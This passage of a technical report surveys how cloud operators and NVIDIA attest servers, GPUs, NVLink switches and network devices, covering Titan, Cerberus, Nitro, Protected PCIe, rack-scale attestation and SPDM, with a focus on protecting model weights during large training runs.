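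These checks identify the software that starts the machine, but a separate system, Binary Authorization for Borg, controls the jobs that run on it. Borg is Google's cluster manager, which runs hundreds of thousands of jobs on clusters of up to tens of thousands of machines. Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg* describes how the system ensures that someone has reviewed and approved a program before Borg deploys it. This applies to every service on Borg. Google (2019) presented the system as a way to reduce insider risk, because an engineer can't simply run unreviewed code on users' data. Lees and Chuvakin (2025) described it again in November, so it appears to still be in use. A lab training on its own machines could use a similar review to catch malicious training code that would pass attestation.

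### Microsoft's host attestation

The root of trust in Microsoft's Azure cloud is a chip called Cerberus, whose certificate leads back to Microsoft's certificate authority. The chip checks firmware against a list of authorised versions. According to Microsoft's *Project Cerberus*, it can cover the host, the baseboard management controller and all peripherals, including network cards.

A Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a standard security component, records what the host loads at boot. It does this in registers that software can read and add to but cannot overwrite. Each addition combines the register's old value with the new measurement *m* and hashes the pair:

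*R*<sub>new</sub> = *H*(*R*<sub>old</sub> ‖ *m*).

The final value therefore depends on all the measurements and their order. A malicious bootloader can't erase the record of its own loading, because it would have to find later measurements that happen to produce the expected value.

According to Microsoft's *Measured boot and host attestation*, every Azure cluster has a Host Attestation Service that runs in a locked-down environment. The host sends it the boot log, and the service compares the log with a policy. Among other things, it checks that the host has the right secure boot keys and that debugging is off. If the host passes, it receives credentials sealed to its identity and register values. It can use these credentials to obtain further permissions.

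If the host fails attestation, Azure blocks all communication with it and opens an incident. Staff look for the cause and for signs of an attack before anyone repairs the host and lets it back in. This is slower than Google's automatic reinstallation but more likely to preserve traces of an intruder. It could also take a lot of staff time if many failures are harmless. Microsoft reports that thousands of hosts go through reboots, operating-system refreshes or repairs every day, and it has to verify each one before letting it rejoin the fleet.

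Microsoft has also extended the check back to the factory. In Project Odyssey, suppliers upload signed lists of the security chips they install, and Microsoft checks the chips' identities during assembly, on arrival at the data centre and before production. Microsoft says it protects the database of these lists with Azure confidential ledger, which uses CCF, so that even highly privileged administrators cannot alter an entry undetected. Servers repeat the check periodically while in service, which should reveal an unauthorised motherboard swap.

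### Putting the root of trust inside the processor

When Titan is a separate chip on the circuit board, someone who can open the server might tap or alter the signals between Titan and the CPU and obtain the decrypted credential. Google includes this attack in its threat model and says that newer designs should defeat it by placing a root of trust in the processor.

Caliptra is an open-source design for a root of trust, the circuit on which the other checks depend. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA established the project in 2022, according to *Caliptra 2.1* (Bryankel, 2025). Version 1.0 provided identity and measurement. Version 2.1, which Microsoft introduced in October 2025, is a complete security subsystem with about 1.64 million logic gates, 62% of them for cryptography and key handling. It adds recovery from bad firmware and protection against attacks by future quantum computers. Because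 the design is public, outsiders can examine it, which they usually can't do with a manufacturer's own root of trust.

In Google's *Titanium hardware security architecture*, Caliptra works alongside Titan, giving each chip package an identity and attestation while Titan continues to protect the boot flash. The Caliptra specification from the CHIPS Alliance, the open-hardware group behind the project, lists Google's and Microsoft's own cloud chips and AMD's server products as committed users. Work has since moved to version 2.2, which was on the programme that CHIPS Alliance (2026) published for an October 2026 hardware summit.

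### Amazon's Nitro System

Amazon Web Services (AWS) separates the hardware that manages a server from the processors that run customers' software. AWS's *The components of the Nitro System* describes a server with two parts: a main board that holds ordinary CPUs, and one or more Nitro Cards, which are small computers that handle networking, storage and management. One of these cards, the Nitro Controller, is the root of trust and the server's only gateway to AWS's management systems.

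The controller boots first and measures its own firmware in stages. An encrypted drive attached to the controller holds the firmware for the rest of the server. If the measurements are unchanged, the controller can use keys locked in a TPM to decrypt what it needs to continue. It then verifies the firmware of the main board and the baseboard management controller, and the Nitro Security Chip releases the CPUs from reset. If the measurements have changed, the data stays encrypted and AWS immediately removes the server from service. The decryption keys serve much the same purpose as Google's sealed credential, because a server with altered firmware can't get what it needs to take work.

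In most configurations the controller then loads the Nitro Hypervisor, which divides the server into virtual machines and assigns any GPUs to them. AWS built the hypervisor without a shell, networking software or any other form of interactive access. An administrator can manage a server only through a restricted interface, and an attacker who broke into the hypervisor would find few tools there.

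In September 2025 AWS announced attestation that lets customers check their own EC2 instances, the virtual machines it rents out, including those with GPUs and AI chips (AWS, 2025). The customer first builds an attestable machine image, whose hash represents all its contents, including code and applications. AWS's *Attestable AMIs* explains that the root file system should be read-only, because any lasting change would alter the measurements at the next restart and make the instance fail attestation.

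*AWS re:Invent 2025*, Kazuya's transcript of a talk by AWS engineer Alex Graf, explains how one measurement can cover a whole machine image. The image packs the kernel, the startup program and the kernel's command line into a single file, and the command line contains a hash of the root file system. The hash of this file therefore covers everything the instance will load. A virtual TPM records the hash, and the Nitro Hypervisor signs a document containing it. AWS's key service can then release a decryption key only to instances with the expected hash. A model owner could start thousands of GPU instances from one image and let only those instances decrypt the model's weights.

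The customer can instead accept any image signed with a particular certificate, which avoids rewriting the key policy after every update. However, old images signed with that certificate still pass. To block a flawed version, the customer has to create a new certificate and rebuild the images, according to AWS's *NitroTPM Attestation Document contents*.

### NVIDIA's check for GPU fleets

Smaller cloud companies can now buy GPUs that come with a fleet-wide firmware check. NVIDIA announced in December 2025 that it was developing optional monitoring software for data-centre operators, and in May 2026 it made the service, Fleet Intelligence, generally available for free. The service draws on NVIDIA's experience running hundreds of thousands of GPUs in its own cloud. Lambda and IREN, which rent out GPUs, tested it early.

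An open-source program on each server reports temperatures, power use, memory errors and the state of the links between GPUs. According to NVIDIA, it also collects signed measurements from each GPU, daily or on demand, and sends them to NVIDIA's attestation service, which returns a pass or fail. Operators see the results on a dashboard and can export them in reports. NVIDIA can digitally sign these reports, according to its *Fleet Intelligence* release notes.

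The service reports a bad GPU to the operator but does not remove it. NVIDIA describes the program as read-only, so it can't change a server's configuration. An operator that wanted something like Google's admission check would have to connect the results to its own scheduler, which it could do through the service's programming interface.

The attestation works on Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs but not on Hopper, so the 16,384 H100s used in the Llama 3 run could have had health monitoring but not firmware checks. NVIDIA's installation guide also limits it to GPUs that are not in confidential-computing mode. It therefore suits operators who trust themselves, and a model owner who wants encrypted GPU memory would need the separate attestation procedure for confidential GPUs.

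### What the model owner still can't verify

**The operator writes the policy and runs the verifier.** Google's control plane specifies what each machine should run and signs that specification. Microsoft runs Azure's Host Attestation Service under its own policy. Anyone who controls these systems could therefore approve a modified hypervisor. Google also offers customers a service for checking confidential virtual machines, but Google maintains the service's approved values and policies. AWS customers do write their own rules for releasing keys. Graf added that they don't have to use AWS's key service, so a model owner could run a key broker elsewhere. But the evidence still depends on the AWS hypervisor's signature.

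**The tenant sees little or no evidence about the host.** Google's and Microsoft's fleet checks send their results to the operators' own schedulers and repair systems. An AWS tenant receives a signed document, but the two registers that would normally record the earliest boot code hold constant values. AWS controls that code and keeps the values constant so that it can update the code safely. None of the listed registers is described as a measurement of the hypervisor, which AWS can replace while customers' instances run. The document shows that the tenant's image is running on a Nitro system, but not which version of Nitro.

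Even when a host boots exactly the hypervisor its operator approved, that hypervisor may still be able to read a tenant's data. Preventing this takes either a confidential virtual machine or a hypervisor that has no means of giving operators access. AWS relies on the second, and in June 2026 it strengthened this protection with a small component that controls all access to customers' memory. Saidi, in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, describes a machine-checked proof that the component keeps virtual machines isolated. So far the proof covers the core operations for starting, running and closing a virtual machine, and it assumes that the compiler and hardware are correct. AWS has released the component only on servers with its Graviton5 processor, so clusters with other CPUs don't yet benefit.

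**Accelerators and switches may fall outside the check.** Titan can protect accelerators and network equipment, and Cerberus can measure network cards. Google's and Microsoft's descriptions of what their chips can cover don't confirm that the companies check every GPU, NVSwitch chip and network switch in a training cluster. AWS offers attestation on GPU instances, but its attestation document covers how the instance booted and includes no signed report from the GPU. Rama (2024) reported on an AWS plan to extend Nitro's encryption to NVIDIA's GB200 systems and AWS's own Trainium2 chips. That encryption would protect data on its way to an accelerator, but the tenant would still need evidence of the accelerator's firmware.

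These systems also evaluate machines one at a time. Admitting 2,048 servers takes 2,048 separate decisions, and the model owner doesn't get one list of all the members to approve.

### How far to trust the operator

The operators can reasonably argue that their checks address the most likely attacks, such as a criminal planting malicious firmware, a supplier shipping an altered board or an employee trying to install an unapproved kernel. Wilson (2026) argues in *Overview of the AWS Nitro System* that confidential computing always requires some trust, and that the engineer's task is to justify it. He points out that AWS has no mechanism for logging in to a Nitro host or reading an instance's memory, and that its service terms make this restriction legally binding. In 2023 AWS had the security company NCC Group review the design. Liguori reports in *AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation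 of its confidential compute capabilities* that the reviewers found no gaps that would compromise these claims, including the claim that no employee can put code directly onto a host.

The blogger deeglaze argues that customers of confidential computing still have to trust their hosting company to some extent, although many people take the technology to mean that the host is hostile and will exploit any hole it finds. In deeglaze's view, attestation is valuable even if it isn't a complete defence, because it makes abuse by the host harder to commit and easier to discover.

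I think this case is strong for a company that trains on its own machines or fully trusts its cloud provider. It is weaker for an owner whose model would be worth stealing even at great expense. NCC Group based its review on interviews, documents and screen sharing, without hands-on tests or a detailed examination of how AWS had implemented particular components. The review describes the design in 2023, and AWS has updated the system since. Even if no single employee can deploy code, the company can, through the same process it uses for security patches. A government order, or an attacker who took over that process, could therefore affect every host. The service terms would give the owner grounds for a lawsuit, but only after the damage was done.

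The operator also chooses which machines a customer gets. deeglaze observes that an attacker needs to extract the fused secrets from only one machine if the cloud provider can send the target's job there. A large training run might reach such a machine by chance. If one server in 10,000 were compromised, the probability that 2,048 servers chosen at random would include at least one is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)<sup>2,048</sup> ≈ 19%.

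A malicious operator could raise that to 100%. This weakness affects confidential virtual machines too, so a model owner needs to know both which devices it has been given and what software they run.

Microsoft says it is moving towards evidence that customers can check for themselves. In 2026 it published the firmware of a security chip it builds into every new Azure server, and argued that this makes trust "verifiable rather than contractual". The chip keeps encryption keys out of the server's memory, which would protect the key to a stored checkpoint. But during training the weights must be in GPU memory, where the chip doesn't protect them.

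A proposed standard may help more with the choice of machines. Engineers from Google and AMD have worked on the proposal, which would let operators and tenants install their own identity certificates on data-centre devices, alongside the manufacturer's. It uses SPDM, a standard protocol for asking a device for its identity and measurements. According to the CHIPS Alliance, a device would create a new key and prove that the key belongs to its attested hardware and software. Early adopters can already use the method through manufacturer-specific messages, and its developers expect it to become part of SPDM 1.5. A tenant could use its certificates to recognise the devices it had enrolled, even if the operator moved them or changed its own inventory.

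## Eight-GPU servers and 72-GPU racks attested as single units

NVIDIA's confidential-computing modes give a tenant signed evidence about the GPUs in a server and the switches that connect them. The fleet checks that Google, Microsoft and Amazon run provide little or no such evidence. NVIDIA's modes also attest devices in groups, because a model split across eight GPUs is only as safe as the least trustworthy of the eight. NVIDIA started with single GPUs in 2023, then added eight-GPU servers, and now advertises protection for a rack of 72. It has documented the server version step by step but has published far less about how the rack version works.

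### Eight GPUs, four switches and one virtual machine

In NVIDIA's first confidential mode, each confidential virtual machine had a single GPU. According to NVIDIA's August release notes (2025), GPUs in this mode cannot exchange data with each other, so the mode is unsuitable for a model too large for one GPU. Protected PCIe mode, for H100 and H200 servers, gives all eight GPUs and all four NVSwitch chips on a board to one confidential virtual machine, so an operator can't divide them among several customers. A cluster of 16,384 GPUs would run 2,048 confidential virtual machines, one per server. NVIDIA made the mode generally available with version 12.8 of CUDA, its GPU programming software, on servers with suitable AMD or Intel CPUs.

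The mode is named after PCI Express (PCIe), the standard connection between a CPU and its devices, because it encrypts the data that crosses this connection. The GPU cannot read the virtual machine's protected memory directly, so the two exchange data through a bounce buffer, an area of ordinary memory that the host can also read. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains that this is safe as long as everything in the buffer is ciphertext. Newer hardware can avoid the bounce buffer. The TDISP protocol brings the GPU inside the CPU's trusted execution environment, and a companion standard, IDE, encrypts the PCIe link itself. Both the CPU and the GPU have to support this, and any PCIe switch between them has to let the encrypted traffic through.

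NVIDIA's *Architecture* sets out the attestation of such a server in 16 steps, which come down to six:

1. The verification tool counts the GPUs and switches and confirms that each is configured for confidential computing.
2. It collects a signed report from each GPU and verifies the reports, either locally or through NVIDIA's remote service.
3. If the GPUs pass, it does the same for the switches.
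4. It compares the claims in the results with a policy.
5. It checks that the GPUs and switches are connected to each other as expected.
6. It marks the GPUs as ready for work.

NVIDIA's *Hopper Multi-GPU (PPCIE) Attestation Example* shows a run in which the eight GPUs share one nonce and the four switches share another. Users cannot change the tool's policy files, so an owner with stricter rules, such as a minimum firmware version, would have to enforce them separately, for instance at the key broker.

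The last step, marking the GPUs as ready, does not prove that they passed attestation. The GPU driver refuses work until the GPUs are marked as ready, but according to the release notes, users can set this mark by hand. A GPU started in debugging mode is marked as ready from the start, even though it fails attestation. The mark therefore helps a careful tenant avoid mistakes, but a key broker should ignore it and examine the signed evidence.

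### Checking the connections

The verifier still has to confirm that the twelve devices share a board. NVIDIA does not explain in detail how its topology check works, but its source code suggests a method. The program that reads a GPU's report contains a function for NVIDIA's list of switch identifiers, and a switch's claims can also identify its links to GPUs. The verifier can therefore compare the reports from both ends of each connection.

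Let *S*(*g*) be the set of switches that GPU *g* lists, and *G*(*s*) the set of GPUs that switch *s* lists. On an H100 board, where every GPU connects to every switch, a consistent set of reports should satisfy

*S*(*g*) = {*s*<sub>1</sub>, …, *s*<sub>4</sub>} for every GPU, and

*G*(*s*) = {*g*<sub>1</sub>, …, *g*<sub>8</sub>} for every switch.

The comparison covers 8 × 4 = 32 GPU-switch pairs, each reported from both ends. An attacker could try to hide a tampered GPU by forwarding the verifier's nonce to a genuine GPU in another server and returning that GPU's report. The signature and nonce would be correct, but the report would list the switches on the genuine GPU's own board, so the comparison would fail.

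An attacker could get around this by forwarding both nonces to a complete second server. All twelve reports would then be consistent, but none would describe the machine about to receive the keys. Only the CPU's evidence can rule this out. If the CPU's report shows that the virtual machine is running NVIDIA's genuine driver and an unmodified verification tool, the key broker can rely on that software to identify the GPUs it is connected to.

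A key broker should therefore make one decision from both kinds of evidence. A single request to Intel's attestation service can cover up to eight GPUs, so an eight-GPU server needs only one. The response contains an overall result and details for each device.

The evidence must cover the switches too. Google Cloud's message format for Protected PCIe has one list of signed GPU reports and another for the switches. Both lists are optional, so a verifier has to reject any message that leaves either one out. NVIDIA's tool can load evidence from a file instead of collecting it from the devices. This is useful for testing, but a broker that accepted such evidence without checking the nonce could approve a server based on old evidence.

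### What plaintext NVLink requires the owner to assume

Protected PCIe encrypts traffic between the CPU and the GPUs, but traffic from one GPU to another crosses NVLink in plaintext. According to NVIDIA's *Protected PCIE Verifier (1.x version)*, the original security model placed NVLink and the switches outside the trusted area, so a GPU had to encrypt everything it sent to another GPU. It did this with its copy engine, the circuit that moves data in and out of memory, and the extra step slowed some workloads. NVIDIA therefore removed this encryption in Protected PCIe mode and changed the model to treat NVLink as trusted.

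This requires the owner to assume that the switches deliver data only to GPUs in the same virtual machine. Attesting the switches and giving the whole board to one customer both support that assumption. The owner also has to assume that nobody has tapped the wires, which attestation can't confirm because a tap doesn't change any firmware.

In *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, the user Yifan-Tan asked whether a physical attack could expose data on NVLink. The respondent confirmed that it could, but listed practical obstacles. NVLink is proprietary, so equipment that can decode its signals may be hard to find. The attacker would probably have to modify the circuit board, and tapping the link might disturb the signal enough for the user to notice. The respondent described the design as an explicit tradeoff between performance and security, made to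 meet customer demand.

These obstacles would probably stop a technician with an hour alone in the server room. They are less likely to stop an operator who owns the building and can work on a server for weeks before handing it over. In a run like Llama 3's, the tapped links would carry the partial results of tensor parallelism, which depend on the training text. If the developer also sharded the weights within each server, the links would carry those too. An attacker who could alter the signals might also change the calculation, since plaintext traffic has no cryptographic protection against tampering.

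### Limits on a long run

Two of the restrictions in NVIDIA's August 2025 release notes matter more for training than for answering users' requests.

Each encrypted transfer between CPU and GPU uses a number called an initialization vector, which must never repeat under the same key. The H100 has a limited supply of these numbers, and if they run out, transfers fail and the application crashes. Changing the key solves the problem, but Protected PCIe can't do this while the virtual machine is running, so the tenant has to shut it down and start a new one. Another reason to restart, according to NVIDIA, is that an attacker who controls the host could record ciphertext for a long time and try to break the key. NVIDIA's notes give no limit on a key's use in days or bytes. In a synchronous run, one restart stops every server, so an operator would probably restart all of them together after saving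 a checkpoint. Each server would then have to pass attestation again before it received the keys.

**Network cards can't reach GPU memory.** Training clusters normally use GPUDirect RDMA, which lets a network card read and write a GPU's memory without involving the CPU. NVIDIA lists it as incompatible with both its single-GPU mode and Protected PCIe. Gradients bound for another server must therefore pass through the bounce buffer into the virtual machine's memory, and the CPU must encrypt them again if the owner doesn't trust the network. With 2,048 servers, all pipeline and data-parallel traffic between servers would take this route.

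Later releases may have removed these limits, particularly on hardware that supports TDISP.

### Encrypted NVLink on Blackwell servers

In August 2025, NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs supported only the single-GPU mode. NVIDIA has since added support for whole servers. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, HGX B200 and B300 systems can protect up to eight GPUs together and encrypt the NVLink traffic between them. A tap on the wires would record only ciphertext, so the owner no longer has to assume that there are no taps. Under NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms* for Confidential Containers, the operator must assign every GPU on the host to the same confidential virtual machine, so the whole server still has to go to one customer.

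How much the owner must still trust the switches depends on where the encryption ends. If a GPU encrypts data for another GPU, a malicious switch can drop or delay the data but cannot read it. If each link is encrypted separately, the switch handles plaintext and needs the same scrutiny as on an H100 board. NVIDIA's overview mentions only NVLink encryption and does not specify which kind. Google Cloud's programming interface has a separate evidence format for the newer multi-GPU arrangement, alongside its formats for single GPUs and Protected PCIe.

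Encryption costs little when a server is running a finished model. NVIDIA compared throughput with confidential mode on and off for a 397-billion-parameter model on a B300 server, and the losses ranged from 1.0 to 7.5%. Training suffers more because the GPUs exchange far more data. Asad and Grunseid's measurement of 10 to 13% on eight B200s now looks like the low end. Tinfoil (2026) ran NVIDIA's NeMo AutoModel training software in an Intel confidential virtual machine with Blackwell GPUs and found that confidential mode reduced training throughput by 18 to 32%. If a run takes *T* days without protection and loses a fraction *f* of its throughput, it takes

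*T* / (1 − *f*)

days with protection. At Tinfoil's figures, a 90-day run would take between 110 and 132 days, even before any extra delay on the network between servers. For a frontier developer, several weeks on a cluster of this size is a large expense, and it gives the developer a strong incentive to settle for plaintext links or trust the operator.

### Why a rack is harder than a server

NVIDIA's GB200 rack divides 72 GPUs among 18 compute trays. Each tray is a separate computer with its own operating system, two CPUs and four GPUs. A virtual machine cannot extend beyond the computer it runs on, so no single virtual machine can contain the rack. But NVLink joins all 72 GPUs, so a program on one tray can directly access GPU memory on another if the switches allow it. A verifier could attest all 18 trays correctly without establishing which GPUs can reach each other.

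The CPUs and GPUs within each tray need composite evidence, as in an eight-GPU server. Checking the connections between trays takes more work. If each GPU connects to all 18 switch chips, there are 72 × 18 = 1,296 pairs to compare, instead of 32 in the eight-GPU server. On an H100 server, the confidential virtual machine has direct access to the switches, so one tool can collect all the evidence. In the rack, the switches are in separate trays and the GPUs belong to 18 different hosts, so the verifier has to combine reports from many sources. NVIDIA says a central component, such as the baseboard management controller, gathers the switch trays' measurements and passes them to the outside verifier.

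An operator can also divide a rack into partitions, groups of GPUs that are allowed to communicate over NVLink. Two customers might each rent 36 GPUs. If the operator adds four of the second customer's GPUs to the first customer's partition, the firmware hashes still match and the wiring is still correct, because the partition is only a setting. The verifier therefore needs a signed list of the GPUs in the partition to compare with the run's membership list.

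The fabric manager, the software that configures the switches, controls this setting. NVIDIA's instructions for Protected PCIe list it among the software that the user installs with the verification tool. On an H100 server, it can therefore run inside the confidential virtual machine, where the CPU's evidence can cover it. In a rack that several customers share, it has to run somewhere that none of them controls, and whoever runs it could change the partitions after attestation. A verifier could attest the fabric manager and request a fresh signed partition list after every change. Alternatively, the GPUs could encrypt their traffic with keys that only the approved members hold, so that a wrongly added GPU could not read it.

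Encryption makes the fabric manager less dangerous, but then the GPUs need a safe way to agree on keys. If every pair of GPUs has its own key, *n* GPUs need

*n*(*n* − 1)/2

keys, which is 28 for a server and 2,556 for a rack. A single key for the whole partition is much simpler. However, anyone who extracted it from one GPU could read all the traffic, and the remaining GPUs would need a new key whenever one of them left.

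### What NVIDIA has published about Vera Rubin

NVIDIA designed the Vera Rubin NVL72 rack to solve these problems. NVIDIA describes it as one security domain containing 72 Rubin GPUs, 36 Vera CPUs and the connections among them. VentureBeat reported that the rack, announced at the CES trade show in January 2026, encrypts every bus and is the first to offer confidential computing across CPUs, GPUs and NVLink. If the product works as described, an owner will not need to trust any of the wires in the rack.

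Two NVIDIA engineers, Nertney and Gilson (2026), gave a talk about attesting such a rack at a confidential-computing conference on 23 June 2026. Their summary mentions a multi-node solution that attests dozens of GPUs, CPUs and NVSwitches as a single trusted system. NVIDIA does not appear to have published a step-by-step description like the one for Protected PCIe, so it is unclear who runs the fabric manager, whether the evidence includes partitions, and how the GPUs agree on keys. An outside expert can't yet judge whether the method would catch the wrongly added GPUs described above.

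Nertney and Gilson also named several problems that NVIDIA cannot solve alone. Companies implement attestation inconsistently, so a verifier that works with one maker's devices may need changes for another's. Some of this already shows in customers' own code. Confident Security, which runs AI models privately for customers, wrote its own Go library to collect evidence from NVIDIA's GPUs and switches. Sam explains in *Open-Sourcing go-nvtrust a Go Library for NVIDIA GPU and NVSwitch Confidential Computing* that the library still sends the evidence to NVIDIA's remote service for verification. Another team's verifier might interpret the same evidence differently.

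Standards for attestation policies also have gaps. A rule for one GPU can be as simple as "these hashes, with debugging off", but a rule for a rack has to cover relations between devices, such as whether all 72 GPUs are in the same partition or whether any tray has older firmware than the others. It also has to cover the case where 71 GPUs pass and one fails. NVIDIA wrote its Protected PCIe rules in Rego, a general-purpose policy language, but two owners who wrote their own rack rules in Rego could easily disagree about the same rack. In a cluster of about 228 racks, this could decide whether a run starts.

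Engineers still have to bind separate components into one trusted system, so that an attacker can't relay evidence or substitute a part. In a relay attack, a genuine device elsewhere answers for a bad one. In a substitution, someone swaps in a different device, perhaps a genuine one with a known hardware flaw, after the original has passed. The topology check guards against some relays on a server, but it can't detect a later swap unless the verifier repeats the check or the original device holds a key that the new one lacks. A rack gives an attacker more opportunities for both, since technicians can replace one tray while the others stay in place.

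### Confidential Bare Metal

On 21 October 2026 NVIDIA announced Confidential Bare Metal for developers of frontier models. A bare-metal customer rents the whole server and runs its own operating system directly on the hardware, without the operator's hypervisor. Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026) reports that the option uses hardware isolation, attestation and access controls to protect the model and data, and lets developers manage their own software.

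In a confidential virtual machine, the hardware protects the workload from the host's operating system and administrators. In the bare-metal version, according to NVIDIA's documentation, the tenant doesn't have to trust the company that owns the infrastructure, but does have to trust its own host software and administrators. This suits a lab that trusts its staff but not its infrastructure provider. It does much less for a lab that worries about its own administrators, because one of them, or an intruder who exploits a bug in the host's operating system, could read the model.

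Evidence for such a server also has to cover more software. The operator had the machine before the tenant did, and may still control the baseboard management controller and firmware updates. A verifier would need to check the boot firmware, the management controller and the host's complete operating system before releasing any keys.

The announcement also extended confidential computing to Grace Blackwell NVL72 racks. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur's 2025 paper, confidential mode on Hopper and Blackwell GPUs requires an Intel or AMD CPU that supports confidential virtual machines, but these racks use NVIDIA's Grace CPU. A bare-metal mode doesn't have to protect a virtual machine from its host, which may be why the racks gained support at the same time. If so, the owner would need to know how the system protects data in the CPU's memory, because an operator with physical access might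 otherwise read training data there before it reaches a GPU.

NVIDIA presents Confidential Bare Metal as one of three current options, alongside Confidential Containers and confidential virtual machines. Sina reports that Google Cloud is extending support to its A4X Max machines, which use GB300 NVL72 racks, and that CoreWeave, Microsoft Azure, Nebius and Nscale also support NVIDIA's confidential computing. It does not specify which option each company offers. Cohere, an AI developer, plans to add the bare-metal option to Model Vault, its service for hosting models privately. NVIDIA plans to build the technology into its DSX OS software, and Cisco, Dell, HPE and Lenovo plan to offer it on certified systems. Sina lists no plans for a training run.

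| System | Unit | Traffic between GPUs | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HGX H100 and H200 | 8 GPUs and 4 NVSwitches in one virtual machine | Plaintext | Available, with published steps |
| HGX B200 and B300 | Up to 8 GPUs in one virtual machine | Encrypted | Available |
| Grace Blackwell NVL72 | 72 GPUs across 18 hosts | Not stated | Support announced in October 2026 |
| HGX and DGX Rubin NVL8 | 8 GPUs with x86 CPUs | Not stated | Support announced in October 2026 |
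| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs | Encrypted | Advertised; detailed method not published |

A developer could therefore attest a cluster of eight-GPU servers today by treating it as 2,048 separate units and adding its own protection for the traffic between them. Using 72-GPU racks would cut the number of units to about 228, but the developer would have to rely on NVIDIA's private assurances about how each rack works.

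### AMD, Google and Amazon

Much less public information is available about accelerators from other makers. AMD's CPUs provide the confidential virtual machines for many NVIDIA servers, but these protect only the CPU side. It is unclear whether a customer can attest AMD's own Instinct accelerators as part of such a machine, or whether Helios, AMD's rack-scale system, will offer evidence for the whole rack. A customer would need signed reports from the accelerators and switches, published reference values to compare them with, and a way to confirm the connections between them.

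Google's Titan chips and the mutual attestation in its Private AI Compute service let Google check its own equipment. Neither gives an outside company training on Google's TPUs a signed report from each TPU or a list of the TPUs that can exchange data during its run.

AWS's attestation document contains no report from the accelerator, so an owner training on Amazon's Trainium chips would have to trust Amazon for the firmware on the chips and the links between them.

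elsiejang1, in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, argues that the security of a model's weights depends on the weakest chip and data centre that hold them. A developer who trains on attested NVIDIA servers but copies the checkpoints to unattested accelerators for testing gives a thief an easier target than the training cluster. The key broker can prevent this by applying the same policy to every machine that asks for a checkpoint key, although that would currently exclude any accelerator that can't produce evidence of its own.

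## Attesting the switches, network cards and DPUs that carry training traffic

More than half of the 52,480 devices in a cluster the size of Llama 3's are switches, network cards or DPUs. NVIDIA publishes lists of what many of its network devices can report about their own firmware, so an owner can already check a good share of them. How much security these checks add depends mainly on whether the servers encrypt their traffic before the network devices handle it.

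### The SPDM exchange

Most of these devices use SPDM, which the standards body DMTF maintains. One side, the requester, sends messages to the other, the responder, which is the device under examination. According to DMTF's *SPDM Specification*, a full check has four stages:

1. **Version and capabilities.** The requester finds out which versions of SPDM the device supports and which functions it offers, such as signed measurements. The two then agree on a hash function and a signature algorithm.
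2. **Certificates.** The requester fetches hashes of the device's certificate chains, and downloads a chain if it doesn't already have a copy. It checks that the chain leads back to a root certificate it trusts, usually the manufacturer's.
3. **Challenge.** The requester sends a nonce, and the device signs it with the private key that matches its certificate.
4. **Signed measurements.** The requester sends another nonce and specifies which measurements it wants. The device returns them with a signature.

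In the challenge stage, the device signs more than the nonce. If *m*<sub>1</sub> to *m*<sub>k</sub> are the messages exchanged so far, in order, it returns

σ = Sign(*H*(*m*<sub>1</sub> ‖ *m*<sub>2</sub> ‖ … ‖ *m*<sub>k</sub>)).

The requester also hashes its own record of the conversation. If someone altered an earlier message in transit, for instance to make the two sides settle on a weaker algorithm, the hashes differ and the signature check fails.

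*Benchmarking the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) for component authentication* (Alves, Albertini and Simplicio, 2023) measured the exchange at tens of milliseconds on a simulated device. SPDM can also set up an encrypted session, but the eight commands in NVIDIA's *SPDM DSP0274* (2025) don't include the key exchange this needs. So on these devices SPDM identifies the hardware and firmware, but the owner has to protect the traffic some other way.

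A device can comply with the SPDM standard without reporting any measurements, because the last two stages are optional. OpenPRoT, an open-source root-of-trust project, requires both stages and SPDM 1.2 or later. NVIDIA's documents mostly describe version 1.1, although its newer tables refer to 1.2. DMTF has since published version 1.4. A buyer who mixes manufacturers therefore has to check that the requester and the devices share an SPDM version.

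### From the device to a remote verifier

The requester is usually the host's baseboard management controller, according to NVIDIA. This controller connects directly to the chips on the board and works even when the main operating system is down. *A UEFI System with SPDM to Protect Against Unauthorized Device Connections* (2026) puts the requester in the server's boot firmware instead.

NVIDIA's *Switch System Attestation View* describes how a remote verifier checks the chips in a GB200 switch tray through the tray's management controller, using Redfish, a standard web interface for managing hardware. The verifier logs in, downloads a list of the components and fetches the certificate chain of the one it wants to check. It then submits a nonce and requests all the measurements. The controller collects them from the component over SPDM, and the verifier downloads the signed result when the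 task finishes.

As in Google's fleet check, the controller can't forge the result. But the switch's own command interface offers the same measurements, and there the nonce is optional. If the verifier omits the nonce, the controller generates one, and the verifier can't tell a new report from an old one.

Both routes are also difficult for a tenant, because they require an account on equipment that the operator administers. The operator could run the request for the tenant with the tenant's nonce, and the signature would protect the contents. But the operator could instead pass the nonce to a healthy switch elsewhere in the building. That switch would also match the published reference values, because they leave out serial numbers. To detect the substitution, the tenant needs a list it has reason to trust of the certificates or serial numbers of the switches in its part of the cluster.

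### What an NVLink switch tray reports

A GB200 rack has 18 NVSwitch chips, two in each of nine trays. Each tray is a small computer with its own CPU, operating system and management controller. NVIDIA lists the parts that can produce evidence:

| Part of the tray | What the evidence covers | Where the signing key is |
|---|---|---|
| Management controller | Its firmware | External root of trust |
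| FPGA, a reprogrammable chip | The configuration it loads | External root of trust |
| CPU | Boot firmware | External root of trust |
| Each of two NVSwitch chips | Firmware | External root of trust |
| CPU | Operating system bootloaders and firmware settings | TPM |

An external root of trust is a separate security chip that measures the flash memory a component boots from. Other NVIDIA devices have an internal root of trust, a security engine built into the chip itself. The newer NVLink 6 switch chip appears to work this way, since its entries in NVIDIA's *NVLink6 ASIC Measurements* include a hash of the security engine's firmware.

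Each external root of trust returns 64 measurements. According to NVIDIA's *eRoT Measurements*, 28 of them have reference values. These cover the firmware of the security chip and of the component it protects, the fuses that block old firmware, and how many times anyone has installed a debug token, which permits the use of debugging functions. Most of the rest are unused or are details such as build dates.

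The evidence is weaker for the tray's operating system. NVIDIA's *TPM Measurements* gives reference values for the boot firmware and the secure boot policy, but not for the register that records the bootloaders. A verifier can confirm that the tray was set to refuse unsigned bootloaders, but can't tell from NVIDIA's values which signed version it started. An owner could record the bootloader value from a tray it trusts and compare other trays' values with it.

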